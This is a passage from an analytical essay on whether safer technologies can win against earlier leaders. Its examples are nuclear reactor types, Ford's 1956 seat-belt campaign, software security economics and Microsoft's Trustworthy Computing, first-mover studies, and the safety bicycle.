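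In Cowan's account, the Soviet atomic bomb test of 1949 added urgency because the US government wanted to show progress in civilian nuclear power too. Rickover's team had the reactor closest to completion, which it had been designing for an aircraft carrier. Rickover proposed a power station as a fall-back in case the government shelved the carrier, since the station would still produce useful knowledge for a later ship. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for reactors, wanted more research first, but it lost the argument. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957.

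By the end of 1960 the navy had launched 13 nuclear ships, and shipyards were building another 33. By then Westinghouse and General Electric, the two main suppliers, had completed or begun eight light water power reactors in the United States and Europe.

European governments had meanwhile founded Euratom to develop nuclear power together. France, which had its own gas graphite reactors, saw Euratom partly as a way to spread them across the continent. But American subsidies for European stations covered only reactor types that had been tested in the United States, which considerably helped Westinghouse, General Electric and their European subsidiaries.

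The two firms then cut their prices. In 1963 General Electric announced the Oyster Creek station in New Jersey, which was expected to produce electricity at 4 mills (0.4 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, 60 per cent below the costs that the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. General Electric sold the plant at a fixed price, so it had to bear any unforeseen costs. Both manufacturers lost money on such contracts, but American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965.

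Liebowitz and Margolis expect subsidies for early buyers to rescue the better design, but the firms that paid them were selling light water reactors, which Cowan considers inferior. Such subsidies help whichever owner can afford them, and the navy had already paid for much of light water's development.

Buyers also committed to large light water reactors well before there was evidence of how they performed. In 1968, the largest light water reactor that had run for at least a year had a capacity of 200 megawatts (MW), while the average reactor ordered that year was designed for 926 MW. European utilities took the rush of American orders as proof that light water was cheap, and American buyers were reassured to see Europeans giving up their own technology for it.

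France switched to light water reactors in 1969, and Britain followed about a decade later. Britain chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor in 1965, its own heavy water design in 1974, and the pressurized water reactor, a light water design, at the end of the 1970s. Its atomic energy authority had considered the heavy water design a better prospect than light water in 1962, but Britain built only a 92 MW prototype.

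Canada's first full-scale Candu, at Douglas Point in Ontario, began producing power in 1967. More than a dozen light water stations, including small ones, were already running.

### How much did experience lower the cost?

Cowan cites the economist Martin Zimmerman, who estimated that the experience of completing a first plant reduced the cost of later ones by 12 per cent, and that completing a second reduced it by another 4 per cent.

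In a 1957 comparison, a gas graphite reactor built in Britain would have produced electricity at 8.0 mills per kilowatt-hour, and a light water reactor built there at 13.1. Light water's cost would have had to fall by 39 per cent to match. Learning at Zimmerman's rate would have closed less than half of that gap over the first two plants. Unless the comparison was wrong, larger stations, subsidies and selling below cost must have closed much of the rest.

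Cowan notes that cost estimates from this period assumed fairly small water reactors, which probably made them look more expensive than they would be at full size. In an earlier set of American studies, summarised in 1954, a boiling water reactor had the lowest estimated cost, at 6.4 mills, but by the studies' own account even a gap of nearly 4 mills might lie within the margin of error.

Zimmerman's figures are also a problem for the lock-in explanation. If builders learn only a third as much from the second plant as from the first, a latecomer can get most of the savings from experience by building just a few plants. In Arthur's model, a lead of that kind may never become unbeatable. In that case, a latecomer's main obstacle was finding somebody to pay for those first few plants.

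### Was light water really worse?

Cowan calls the evidence that light water is inferior "not incontrovertible", and most of it concerns cost and reliability. Cowan defines the *superior* technology as the one that would have produced the largest net benefits if it had survived. Those benefits can include safety, but a design could also be superior just because it was cheaper to run.

Heavy water reactors were the most reliable. By 1987 they had produced a larger share of their possible output than light water reactors had. Light water looks much better if each country counts once, rather than each reactor, because of excellent results in Belgium and Sweden, but it still comes second.

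Gas graphite reactors are harder to defend. Britain scaled up the AGR from a prototype of about 30 MW to reactors of about 600 MW, and let three consortia build the first stations to three different designs, so they learned little from each other. Dungeness B, the first ordered, produced no power until 1983. These failures had more to do with cost and scaling than with American competition. Yet Cowan adds that the AGR had looked more reliable than other reactors since the mid-1980s, which suggests that Britain gave up on it just before it began to work well.

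We can't tell from accidents which design is safer either. In October 1957 a fire in a graphite reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland. That reactor made plutonium for bombs and was cooled by air that fans blew through it and out of a chimney. Magnox reactors are cooled by carbon dioxide in a closed circuit, so the Windscale fire is little guide to how often they would fail, though it did show that graphite has hazards of its own. Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 both involved light water reactors, but so many more of these are in use that we'd expect them to have most of the accidents even if every type were equally dangerous.

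Too few heavy water and gas graphite reactors exist for a good comparison of accident rates with light water reactors. Suppose light water reactors had one severe accident in every 4,000 reactor-years. Today's 54 heavy water and gas graphite reactors would have to run for about 220 years without a severe accident before anyone could say, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate was lower. The case for their safety therefore rests on engineering arguments like those above. These are good reasons to think that a low power density helps, but they don't show that a Candu or an AGR as built was safer overall.

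### Was it timing, or the state?

Countries differed in which reactor they built first, and gas-graphite reactors' early lead in civilian stations was not enough to keep them ahead. Britain opened its first Magnox station, Calder Hall, in October 1956, fourteen months before Shippingport. Lindberg writes that gas-cooled reactors seemed "poised to dominate" in the early years. PWRs became the most common type only in the 1970s, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026).

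Light water reactors had a head start because engineers and factories had already built them for the navy. The government had paid for that experience, so the effects of timing and state support are hard to separate. A light water reactor offered for sale in 1957 would have been an expensive newcomer without the naval work. Given that work, the tied subsidies and the fixed prices, it could perhaps have arrived several years later and still have won the American market.

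Every reactor design that lasted had government support, which could keep a design in use despite a much larger rival. Canada kept building Candus at home long after most countries had settled on light water, and India still builds heavy water reactors. Timing probably mattered most in countries without a design of their own, where utilities were choosing when light water reactors had many orders and Candu had one full-scale station.

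Gas graphite reactors fail the second of the four tests for a real case, since they did not arrive later than light water reactors. Candu comes closer because it did arrive later, it lost most of the world market, and timing was plausibly a main cause. But it has not been proven safer. If it was safer, the outcome looks like an unforeseeable (second-degree) error rather than an avoidable one, because the cost studies of the 1950s contradicted one another.

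Gas graphite and heavy water reactors owed their safety advantages largely to choices that governments made for other reasons, so this was not a contest between a careful maker and a hasty one. Lindberg points out that these reactors could change their fuel while running, which suited governments that wanted plutonium for weapons. Natural uranium also appealed to countries without enrichment plants. Some of the reactors' builders did worry about accidents. At a United Nations conference in Geneva, Christopher Hinton, who led Britain's reactor building, recalled that one of Richard Trevithick's early steam boilers had exploded, killing eight people and delaying the steam engine by many years.

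### Where the contest stands now

Light water's lead has kept growing. *In Operation & Suspended Operation Reactors*, a table from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, lists 417 operating reactors, of which 353 are light water reactors with about 90 per cent of the capacity. Another 46 are heavy water reactors, and the eight remaining gas graphite reactors are all British AGRs. The IAEA's *Under Construction Reactors* (2025) lists 62 reactors as of December 2025, of which 57 are light water.

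Eight of the ten latest construction starts in the World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database*, which run to November 2026, are for light water reactors. One of the eight is a 300 MW boiling water reactor at Darlington in Ontario, the home province of the Candu reactor.

Some of those reactors, however, use a safety idea that was once an advantage of their rivals. In 1992 the National Research Council reviewed two mid-sized light water designs, Westinghouse's AP-600 and General Electric's SBWR, that relied on gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps for emergency cooling. The Darlington reactor descends from the SBWR, and two of the recent Chinese starts use a design that descends from the AP-600. This is the outcome labelled "copying" in the heater town's table, since the design that won the market now has part of what made its rivals attractive.

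China has also revived the gas-cooled reactor in a new form. Its HTR-PM, at Shidao Bay in Shandong province, uses graphite as a moderator and helium as a coolant. The fuel is packed into graphite balls, each containing thousands of coated uranium grains. The coatings hold in radioactive material at temperatures that would destroy ordinary fuel. Germany built the first of these pebble bed reactors, but closed its commercial one in 1989 after it had run for the equivalent of only 423 days at full power.

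In August and September 2023, engineers at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant cut the power to the cooling equipment of each of its two reactors while it was producing 200 MW of heat. According to *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, an assessment by German reactor safety experts at GRS, the helium blowers and water pumps stopped, and operators isolated the steam generators. The shutdown rods dropped in, and the remaining heat escaped by conduction, radiation and natural circulation. It was the first such demonstration at a commercial scale. In a test at a smaller Japanese reactor, Japan's atomic energy agency, the JAEA, went further in one respect by keeping the control rods out when it stopped the cooling at full power, relying on the rising temperature to damp the chain reaction.

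GRS nevertheless rejects the label "inherently safe" for the HTR-PM as a whole. The tests show that the reactor can survive a loss of cooling, but air or steam could still get into the core and react with the hot graphite, although serious air ingress would need two leaks at once. The plant also has no pressure-tight containment building, because its designers rely on the fuel coatings to hold in most of the radioactive material. Since the HTR-PM is a much later design, its results can't show that the gas graphite reactors of the 1960s were safer than their rivals.

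Dong (2025) explains in *Featured article on Nature Communications* that designers usually limit each pebble bed reactor to about 200 MW of heat so that it can cool itself. Matching a large PWR, which produces about 3,000 MW of heat, would take about 15 of them. According to the Chinese researchers quoted in Power Magazine, electricity from the HTR-PM costs about 20 per cent more than electricity from commercial PWRs, but they expect mass production to remove the difference. That seems possible, because a 16 per cent saving, which is Zimmerman's estimate for early American plants, would leave the HTR-PM only about 1 per cent more expensive.

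That calculation assumes the plant runs well, and so far it has not. The World Nuclear Association's *Shidao Bay 1* reports that the plant produced 15.6 per cent of its possible output in 2024 and 43.8 per cent in 2025. The world average for 2025 was 83.7 per cent. A first plant often has trouble, but a buyer comparing it with a PWR today would have reasons to reject it that are unrelated to the PWR's head start.

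Licensing adds a form of lock-in that Arthur's model leaves out. Regulators wrote their rules as light water reactors spread, and Lindberg argues that the detailed American approach makes it especially hard to license anything else. According to GRS, for example, requirements about core meltdown and some rules about cooling do not apply directly to a reactor whose fuel is designed not to melt. Regulators in several countries are working on guidelines for these reactors. The American regulator showed that it can approve other types in December 2023, when it allowed Kairos Power to build a test reactor cooled by molten salt.

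State support has again been decisive for the gas-cooled design. China approved the HTR-PM as a national research project in 2006 (Zhu, 2024, *China's top 10 breakthroughs in science and technology in 2023*). The reactor did not enter commercial operation until December 2023, and few private firms could wait 17 years for a first sale.

On 6 November 2026, builders poured the first concrete for a larger successor at Xuwei in Jiangsu province, according to World Nuclear News' *Construction of Chinese HTGR begins* (2026). The 660 MW unit will stand beside two PWRs and supply a petrochemical complex. The PWRs will make steam, and the gas-cooled reactor, which runs much hotter, will heat it to the temperatures the factories need. Lindberg had suggested that new reactors might overcome light water's lead by starting in niche markets such as industrial heat. Xuwei is one such market, and the gas-cooled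 reactor does not have to displace light water reactors there because it will heat the steam they produce.

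## Do buyers reward safety?

Governments and utilities chose the world's reactors, mostly without asking the people who would live near them, whereas car buyers choose for themselves and are often in the crash with their families. Customers should therefore be more willing to pay for safety in cars than anywhere else. Yet the American car industry long maintained that "safety doesn't sell", and its favourite evidence was Ford's experience in 1956. The Henry Ford's museum page, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, still gives that account. Ronan (1979) re-examined the sales figures in *Seat Belts*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, and concluded nearly the opposite.

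### What Ford offered

By 1955 Ford had good reason to think seat belts worked. Researchers at Cornell University had found that being thrown out of a car more than doubled the risk of a significant injury. Ford then compared 81 crashed cars that had belts with 81 similar ones that did not, and found about 60 per cent less injury with belts.

The 1956 models went on sale in September 1955. Every Ford had stronger door latches, a mirror that shed less glass and a steering wheel designed to collapse slowly under the driver's chest. Padding for the dashboard and sun visors cost $16, or $25 with belts, which puts the belts at $9, though Ronan elsewhere gives about $30 for a pair fitted to the front seat. Ford did not make belts standard, because five in every car would have cost it more than $37 million a year and few people had asked for them. Nash, a smaller car maker, had put belts in 40,000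 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of them.

Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division, was the campaign's main backer. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 per cent to $21.8 million and set aside a third of it for safety. A crane lifted a Ford off the ground by its seat belt on live television. Dealers received brochures with pictures of crashed Fords next to pictures of crashed Chevrolets.

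A month after the launch, almost 60 per cent of car owners in a national survey understood what the safety package was for and connected it with Ford. At the Chicago Automobile Show, 31 per cent of those who wanted a Ford gave safety as their major reason, compared with 14 per cent of people who bought one.

About one buyer in seven ordered belts, according to a Ford press release, or 11.2 per cent by another count that Ronan cites. Padding went into 45 per cent of cars. Ford pointed out that only 25 per cent of buyers had ordered automatic transmission in its first year, and only 4 per cent power steering, but those options cost far more than a belt, so the comparison makes belts look more popular than they were. But the orders may understate how many people wanted belts, because Ford could not keep its dealers stocked. McNamara told Congress that the buckle makers had been supplying about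 50 a month and that Ford suddenly wanted 1,000 a day.

### Did safety cost Ford sales?

Ford kept pace with General Motors (GM) until late December 1955, when GM began to pull ahead. In late January Ford's top management ordered its publicists to play down safety and promote styling and performance. The new advertisements appeared in March, and by late summer none mentioned safety. Curbside Classic's *1956 Ford Customline* attributes the remark "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars" to Henry Ford II.

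Ronan's tables give these shares of the American market, in per cent:

| | 1955 | 1956 | 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford (the make) | 21.9 | 23.1 | 25.0 |
| Chevrolet | 22.8 | 26.3 | 24.3 |
| Ford Motor Company, all makes | 27.6 | 28.4 | 30.4 |

It is hard to find evidence in Ford's 1956 sales that its safety design was a commercial disaster. The Ford make gained market share that year. The company's factory sales fell by 25.5 per cent, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6 per cent. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* slightly overstates Ford's performance in saying that it lost no ground to Chevrolet, since Chevrolet's lead in market share grew from 0.9 to 3.2 percentage points.

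Chevrolet's new styling could explain that gap. GM had substantially restyled the Chevrolet, offered it in 20 models and advertised its racing wins, while the Ford had hardly changed since 1955. GM's total share was 50.8 per cent in both years, so its other makes must have lost roughly what Chevrolet gained. Frightened customers therefore don't seem to have left Ford in large numbers.

Some Ford officials believed that the campaign had rescued a bad year by selling about 200,000 more cars than expected. That figure is close to 14 per cent of the Ford Division's 1.47 million customers, so whoever produced it may have assumed that every buyer who put safety first would otherwise have bought another make. Some of them would surely have bought a Ford anyway. Most likely, styling gave Chevrolet its lead and safety helped Ford a little, but nobody can be sure because Ford did not sell the same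 car anywhere without the campaign.

GM may also have talked Ford out of it. Ronan repeats a claim by the safety campaigner Ralph Nader that a GM executive telephoned Ford's head of sales in December 1955 to object, and that others appealed to former GM men in Ford's management. GM argued that talk of crashes would spoil the pleasure of driving and hurt every car maker's sales. Nader was a fierce critic of GM, so his claim needs some caution. If it is true, Ford gave way to a competitor's lobbying rather than to its customers' choices.

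Ford's safety features arrived on time with the rest of the 1956 models and ahead of GM's seat belts, and no faster rival took its market. Instead, Ford partly abandoned its safety effort. It kept the package on sale in 1957 but stopped advertising safety and added no new safety features.

The campaign also prompted some copying while it lasted. By late autumn 1955 GM was offering seat belts too, although it had previously refused to and its safety engineer had chaired an industry committee that called them "not essential for safe driving". According to Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first*, Chevrolet offered them with little promotion.

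Ronan estimates that Ford's retreat delayed belts by ten years and led to 200,000 deaths. The estimate is ten times Ford's own forecast that belts in general use would save 20,000 lives a year. But belts only save lives when people wear them. University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* reports that only 15 per cent of Americans said they wore belts before the campaigns of the 1980s, when seat belt laws were still rare. At that rate, belts in every car would have saved about 30,000 lives over the ten years.

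### Why people may not pay for safety they want

At least six Ford buyers in seven did not order belts. Some of them had the facts wrong. Many people thought it safer to be thrown clear of a crash, or feared that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car. Only 0.2 per cent of cars in injury accidents caught fire, and 0.3 per cent ended up under water. In terms of the earlier model, these drivers felt only a small share (q) of the benefit, although they would have received nearly all of it.

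Better-informed drivers still could not tell a good belt from a bad one. Early in 1956 Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, bought 39 brands and tested their crash strength. Buckles broke, stitching tore and floor brackets gave way, and 26 brands failed. GM had copied the idea of a belt, but the failures included belts it offered as options through Chevrolet and Pontiac.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explains how this kind of ignorance can drive good products out of a market. Suppose a good belt costs $7 to make and is worth $12 to a driver. A bad belt costs $2 and is worth $3, because it holds only in minor bumps. Drivers know that a third of the belts on sale are good, as in the Consumers Union test, but they can't tell which. A belt picked at random is then worth (12 + 3 + 3) / 3 = $6. Sensible drivers won't pay more than that, so makers of good belts, who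 need at least $7, stop selling them. Drivers soon realise only bad belts are left and pay at most $3, even though each would gladly have paid $7 for a belt they knew was good.

In this example, good belts can stay on sale only if they make up more than four ninths of the market. Even then, both kinds sell at the same price, and the maker of bad belts earns $5 more on each one, so new firms have a strong incentive to make bad belts. The number of belt makers rose from about eight to at least 36 around the time Ford's campaign began.

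In Akerlof's own example, the market for used cars vanishes. The cars' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times its quality to a buyer, so every car should sell. But at any price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth only three quarters of p to buyers, so they refuse. Lowering the price drives out the best remaining cars, so the average quality falls too and buyers still refuse.

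No one in this argument has a head start, so such failures don't pass the fourth test for a real case, which is that timing was a main cause. They may still look much like real cases from the outside.

Akerlof lists several remedies, among them guarantees, brand names and licences. Guarantees work better for refrigerators than for seat belts, since a refund is little use to someone whose belt broke in a crash. A brand name lets customers punish a bad maker by buying elsewhere next time, but most belts never face a serious crash, so most customers never learn whether theirs was good. Ford could still put its name on a belt, and it did sell belts that met the government's standard for aircraft. A standard for car belts would have helped every maker of good ones. The American Standards Association began work on one in 1954 but dropped it after the car makers' trade association, which GM dominated,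 opposed the project.

Informing buyers would not be enough to make them reward safety where a product mainly protects other people. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* cites an example from the economist Hal Varian. Computer owners might spend $100 on software that protects their own machines, but they are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop criminals using those machines to attack Amazon or Microsoft.

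### Why software makers ship first and fix later

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, recalls in *Security Economics* that people sometimes credit a talk he gave in December 2001 with founding a new field, though he thinks the story is more complicated. He argued that bad incentives cause insecure software at least as much as bad engineering does. Network effects, high switching costs and the low cost of making extra copies tend to give one firm most of the market, so getting there early matters enormously. Anderson therefore called Microsoft's reputed approach, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", perfectly rational, though some people blamed it on Bill Gates's character.

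Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a market is worth £100 million to whoever wins it. A firm has an 80 per cent chance of winning if it ships now, and a 30 per cent chance if it first spends six months on security. If it ships now and wins, it must spend £40 million on repairs. Shipping now is then worth 0.8 × (100 − 40) = £48 million, while waiting is worth £30 million, even if the early security work is free. Waiting would be worth more only if the repairs cost over £62.5 million. Without network effects, the same delay might reduce the firm's chance only from 80 to 75 per cent. Waiting would then be worth £75 million, compared with £48 million for shipping now.

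Customers also bear much of the repair cost. Anderson cites an estimate that the support costs Microsoft left to its users far exceeded the company's revenue.

Security can slow a firm's growth directly. An operating system needs other companies to write programs for it, and strict security makes that harder. Anderson uses this to explain why Windows 95 and 98 had so little security and why programmers could easily bypass the controls in Windows NT. The heater town would have a similar problem if the Ward's safety valve made shops less willing to stock its cartridges.

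Software buyers also face the lemons problem. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes the researchers' view that most users can't tell good security from bad, so developers earn nothing for making their code stronger. Official evaluations may not help much, because under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, the seller chooses and pays the evaluator and so has a reason to look for a lenient one. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases and thought the scheme had performed satisfactorily in none of them.

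Fixing a product after release is also harder than it sounds. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but there is only a 1 per cent chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, which doesn't follow from the other figures, but the attacker has the advantage either way.) One way to reduce this advantage is to make a change that removes many bugs at once, such as improving the compiler, the tool that turns programmers' code into a working program.

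This explains why a winning firm would sell insecure software, but it does not show that a more secure rival lost. Anderson's main example is the PC's victory over Apple's Mac. He attributes that victory to the PC's larger supply of programs and does not claim that the Mac was safer.

### Microsoft gets to version 3

Microsoft eventually made security its highest priority, the second half of what Anderson described, but only after its antitrust trial. By the time of that trial, it had over 95 per cent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs, according to the court's conclusions as published by PBS.

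In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through Microsoft's software. That September the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both to look at alternatives to Microsoft's web server, Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001) reported. One complaint was that patches arrived "almost weekly". In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security engineer Michael Howard recalls that the worms made some customers reconsider the server and led the compiler team to consider adding more defences.

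On 15 January 2002 Gates sent all employees a memo, which The Register printed in full as *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). He wrote that Microsoft had won users with new features, but that from now on, whenever a new feature competed with fixing a security problem, "we need to choose security". An analyst quoted in Swoyer's *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (2002) was surprised that Microsoft was only now hearing this, since its users had been complaining loudly for some time.

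Microsoft probably listened to buyers in 2002 partly because it did not have them locked in to some of its products. Web server customers could now leave, and Gartner could name two rival products, whereas a company unhappy with desktop Windows had few practical alternatives. Gates's memo is also largely about .NET, a new platform for online services that Microsoft still had to persuade people to adopt.

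The change slowed Microsoft's work. A slide from USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): "Trustworthy Computing"*, citing the *New York Times*, says that 7,000 programmers were to stop development in February 2002 for security training. *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (Swoyer, 2003) reports that work on the next server system, Windows Server 2003, almost stopped. Microsoft then made security part of every stage of development, ending with a review by a separate team before release. In *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, Lipner and Howard (2005) say that the first security drives significantly affected schedules and would have been much harder without support from top management, but that the benefits outweighed the costs. A firm with 95 per cent of its market can stop development for a month more easily than one still trying to establish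 itself.

The software did improve. According to Microsoft, it issued 40 security bulletins rated critical or important for Windows 2000 Server in its first 320 days on sale, and 9 for Windows Server 2003 in the same period. In an interview published by Microsoft, Howard gave a smaller drop of 63 per cent in serious vulnerabilities in the first year, perhaps because one bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities. These are Microsoft's own counts and include only the flaws that somebody found, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

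Customers got the benefit gradually. A columnist predicted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Viewpoint Windows Server 2003 Security* (2003) that the more secure servers would take several years to reach even half of those in use, and that desktop machines would take a few years longer. Anderson's rational firm considers only its own repair costs when it decides to secure its product later, but in the meantime its customers keep using the old version and attackers keep exploiting it.

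The new priority did not last either. In 2023 Chinese state hackers broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of senior American officials. The US Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" (Schneier on Security, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, 2024). Claims Journal (2024) reported that the attackers had breached 22 organisations and that the board said Microsoft's practices had "deprioritized" security investment and risk management.

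### Do software buyers pay for security now?

Some large customers say they want safety. In April 2025, JPMorgan Chase's head of information security told software companies to put security ahead of rushing out features (Opet, 2025, *An open letter to third-party suppliers*). SC Media UK's *JPMorgan CISO* quotes Opet as saying that fierce competition leads to "rushed product releases without comprehensive security built in or enabled by default". Anderson had made a similar argument 24 years earlier.

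A complaint is weaker evidence than a purchase, though, and this one suggests that JPMorgan can't get secure software just by choosing better suppliers. If it could, it would have little need to appeal to them in public. JPMorgan is a huge customer with its own security experts, so it should suffer less from the lemons problem than almost any other buyer. But Opet says that software is now often available only as an online service, which leaves even a bank of that size with less choice.

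Smaller buyers seem to press less hard for security. Nearly two thirds of British businesses do not make cyber risk from their suppliers a priority, according to a BlueVoyant survey cited by CeFPro Connect. BlueVoyant sells security services, so it benefits from such findings, and a firm can care about security without making it a priority. But if the survey is roughly right, a supplier that delays a feature to make it secure can expect about a third of these customers to value the delay, while the others may notice only that a competitor released the feature first.

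## When has the safer latecomer won?

A software firm that skips security work to ship sooner is betting that being first is worth a lot. Marketing researchers have studied the history of many products and found that this bet succeeds less often than managers used to believe.

### Does being first pay?

For years the evidence seemed to favour pioneers. Much of it came from PIMS, a database of survey answers from businesses, in which pioneers had an average market share of 29 per cent. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, pointed out that PIMS left out failed firms. It also let firms classify themselves, and 52 per cent claimed to be pioneers, sometimes several in the same market.

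Golder and Tellis studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from chewing gum to video recorders. They used books and periodicals, preferring those published when each product was new. They define a "market pioneer" as the first firm to sell in a category, which may not be the firm that invented the product. A pioneer fails when it stops selling in the category under its original brand name. They could not identify the first seller in 14 old categories, such as soap and flour, so they calculated their rates from the other 36.

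They also looked at "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when a category's sales began to grow quickly:

| | Market pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. In categories that began after the Second World War, the average was five years.

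The table is biased towards early leaders, because a firm joins that group only once it has won a large share, whereas a pioneer is counted from its first sale. The pioneers' figures are more reliable, though if anything they may be too high, since Golder and Tellis took 19 of the 36 categories from lists of long-lasting leaders or famous pioneers. Even so, only four pioneers still led: Crisco shortening, Coca-Cola, Bell telephones and RCA colour televisions.

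Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, dispute Golder and Tellis's classification of 3M as the pioneer in copying machines. Golder and Tellis chose 3M because it entered in 1950, nine years before Xerox, but Lieberman and Montgomery argue that Xerox pioneered a different product, the plain-paper copier. If Xerox counts as the pioneer, five of the 36 pioneers still led, or 14 per cent. That changes the result little, but Golder and Tellis warn that any leader can be called a pioneer if critics can always define the category more narrowly.

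Being first can still be worthwhile for a time. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of the PIMS data in which William Boulding and Markus Christen found that pioneers made higher profits for about 12 to 14 years and lower profits after that. A manager deciding whether to delay a launch may care mostly about those first 12 years. Lieberman nevertheless told UCLA Anderson Review, for its article *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, that "on balance, first-movers don't do well".

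None of these studies measures safety. Golder and Tellis left out product quality, so a latecomer in their data may have won with a safer product, a cheaper one or more advertising. Their results suggest that firms can often survive arriving late, but don't show whether this holds for firms that were late because they were careful.

### When does a lead last?

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) lists three sources of advantage for pioneers: better technology, control of scarce assets such as good sites, and buyers' switching costs. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects. In *First Mover Advantage* (2010), Lieberman writes that seizing scarce assets seldom gives a firm a large advantage in practice.

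Followers have advantages too, because they can learn from the pioneer's mistakes and copy what works. Lieberman and Montgomery cite the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65 per cent of the pioneer's cost. Rivals duplicated 60 per cent of such innovations within four years.

Suarez and Lanzolla (2007), in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory*, argue that a pioneer's chance of keeping its lead depends on how fast the technology and the market are changing. A short version of the argument in Zawya (2005) uses Hoover and Sony as examples. Hoover sold its first upright vacuum cleaner in 1908, and by 1930 fewer than 5 per cent of households had bought one. The technology changed just as slowly, so Hoover had decades to adapt. A pioneer with strong resources can also keep its lead when the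 market grows fast but the technology is stable, as Sony supposedly did with the Walkman of 1979. However, Golder and Tellis list Panasonic as the pioneer of the personal stereo, nine years before Sony, so Sony may be a follower that people remember as the first.

A first mover's lead is most fragile when technology is changing quickly. Gomez, Lanzolla and Pablo Maicas (2016) tested this on European mobile phone companies in *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages*. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

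A safer latecomer should therefore have its best chance while engineers are still making large improvements, as they were with bicycles in the 1880s and airliners in the 1950s.

### The safety bicycle

In 1880, a bicycle had to be dangerous to be fast. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so each turn moved the rider forward by one circumference of the wheel, and a maker who wanted more speed had to build a bigger wheel. *Emergent Process of a Dominant Design* (Tsuchihashi, 2014) describes front wheels 1.5 metres across and speeds of up to 30 kilometres an hour. Reaching that speed on such a wheel takes about 106 turns of the pedals a minute, which would produce only 18 kilometres an hour on a 36-inch (91-centimetre) wheel.

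A penny-farthing rider sat high and close to the front axle, and a loose stone could throw him off headfirst. Such falls were common enough to be called "headers". The Science Museum Group's *Penny Farthing Bicycle* notes that the saddle could be more than 1.5 metres above the road, and that long skirts kept all but a few women from riding.

Tricycles, which were safer than high-wheelers, were already on sale. British makers had produced more than 200 models by 1884, and tricycles later became popular with American society women. But they were slower than high-wheelers and hard to store, and they never became the standard design.

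A chain removed the link between speed and wheel size. When the chain runs from a large cog at the pedals to a small one at the wheel, the wheel turns more than once for each turn of the pedals. The Kangaroo of 1884 had a 36-inch front wheel, which its chains geared up to the equivalent of a 60-inch one. A rider turning the pedals 106 times a minute would again reach 30 kilometres an hour.

The Kangaroo's chains still drove the front wheel. John Kemp Starley's Rover used a chain to drive the back wheel instead, so the rider could sit between two wheels of similar size. Ritchie explains in *Bicycle Racing and Recreation* that such bicycles were more stable and could not pitch forwards. The case that they were safer is convincing, although it rests on this geometry rather than on accident counts.

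Starley showed the first Rover in London at the end of January 1885, according to Grace's Guide's *1885 Stanley Cycle Show*. A newspaper report on the next year's show, reprinted in Grace's Guide's *1886 Stanley Cycle Show*, said Starley's firm already had "a host of imitators". The reporter called this type of bicycle "one of the speediest of the day" and "safe in something more than name". The Kangaroo's own makers exhibited a rear-wheel-drive bicycle beside it.

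The safety bicycle had lost most of its speed disadvantage before John Boyd Dunlop invented his pneumatic tyre in 1888. Its remaining fault was vibration, which makers were trying to reduce with springs. Dunlop's tyre absorbed the vibration and made the bicycle faster. At a meeting in Belfast in 1889, a bicycle with pneumatic tyres won all four races.

The high-wheeler came into general use around 1875 and went out of it around 1890, by Ritchie's dates. The safety bicycle therefore needed about five years to replace a design that had been standard for ten. British cyclists held their first championships for safety bicycles in 1889. (These dates come from historians and race records, not from sales of each type, so they are approximate.)

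Many of the buyers were new to cycling. The high-wheeler had been a favourite of clubs and of young people looking for adventure, according to The Henry Ford's *Young Men with High-Wheel Bicycles and Safety Bicycle, circa 1885*. Some of them may have enjoyed the danger. Starley didn't have to convert these riders, because the Rover suited people who would never have ridden a high-wheeler. With the safety bicycle, cycling became "enormously popular, among both men and women", according to Science Museum Group's *Rover safety bicycle*. Warwickshire Industrial Archaeology Society's *Bicycle Industry* estimates that Coventry alone produced 300,000 cycles in 1906.

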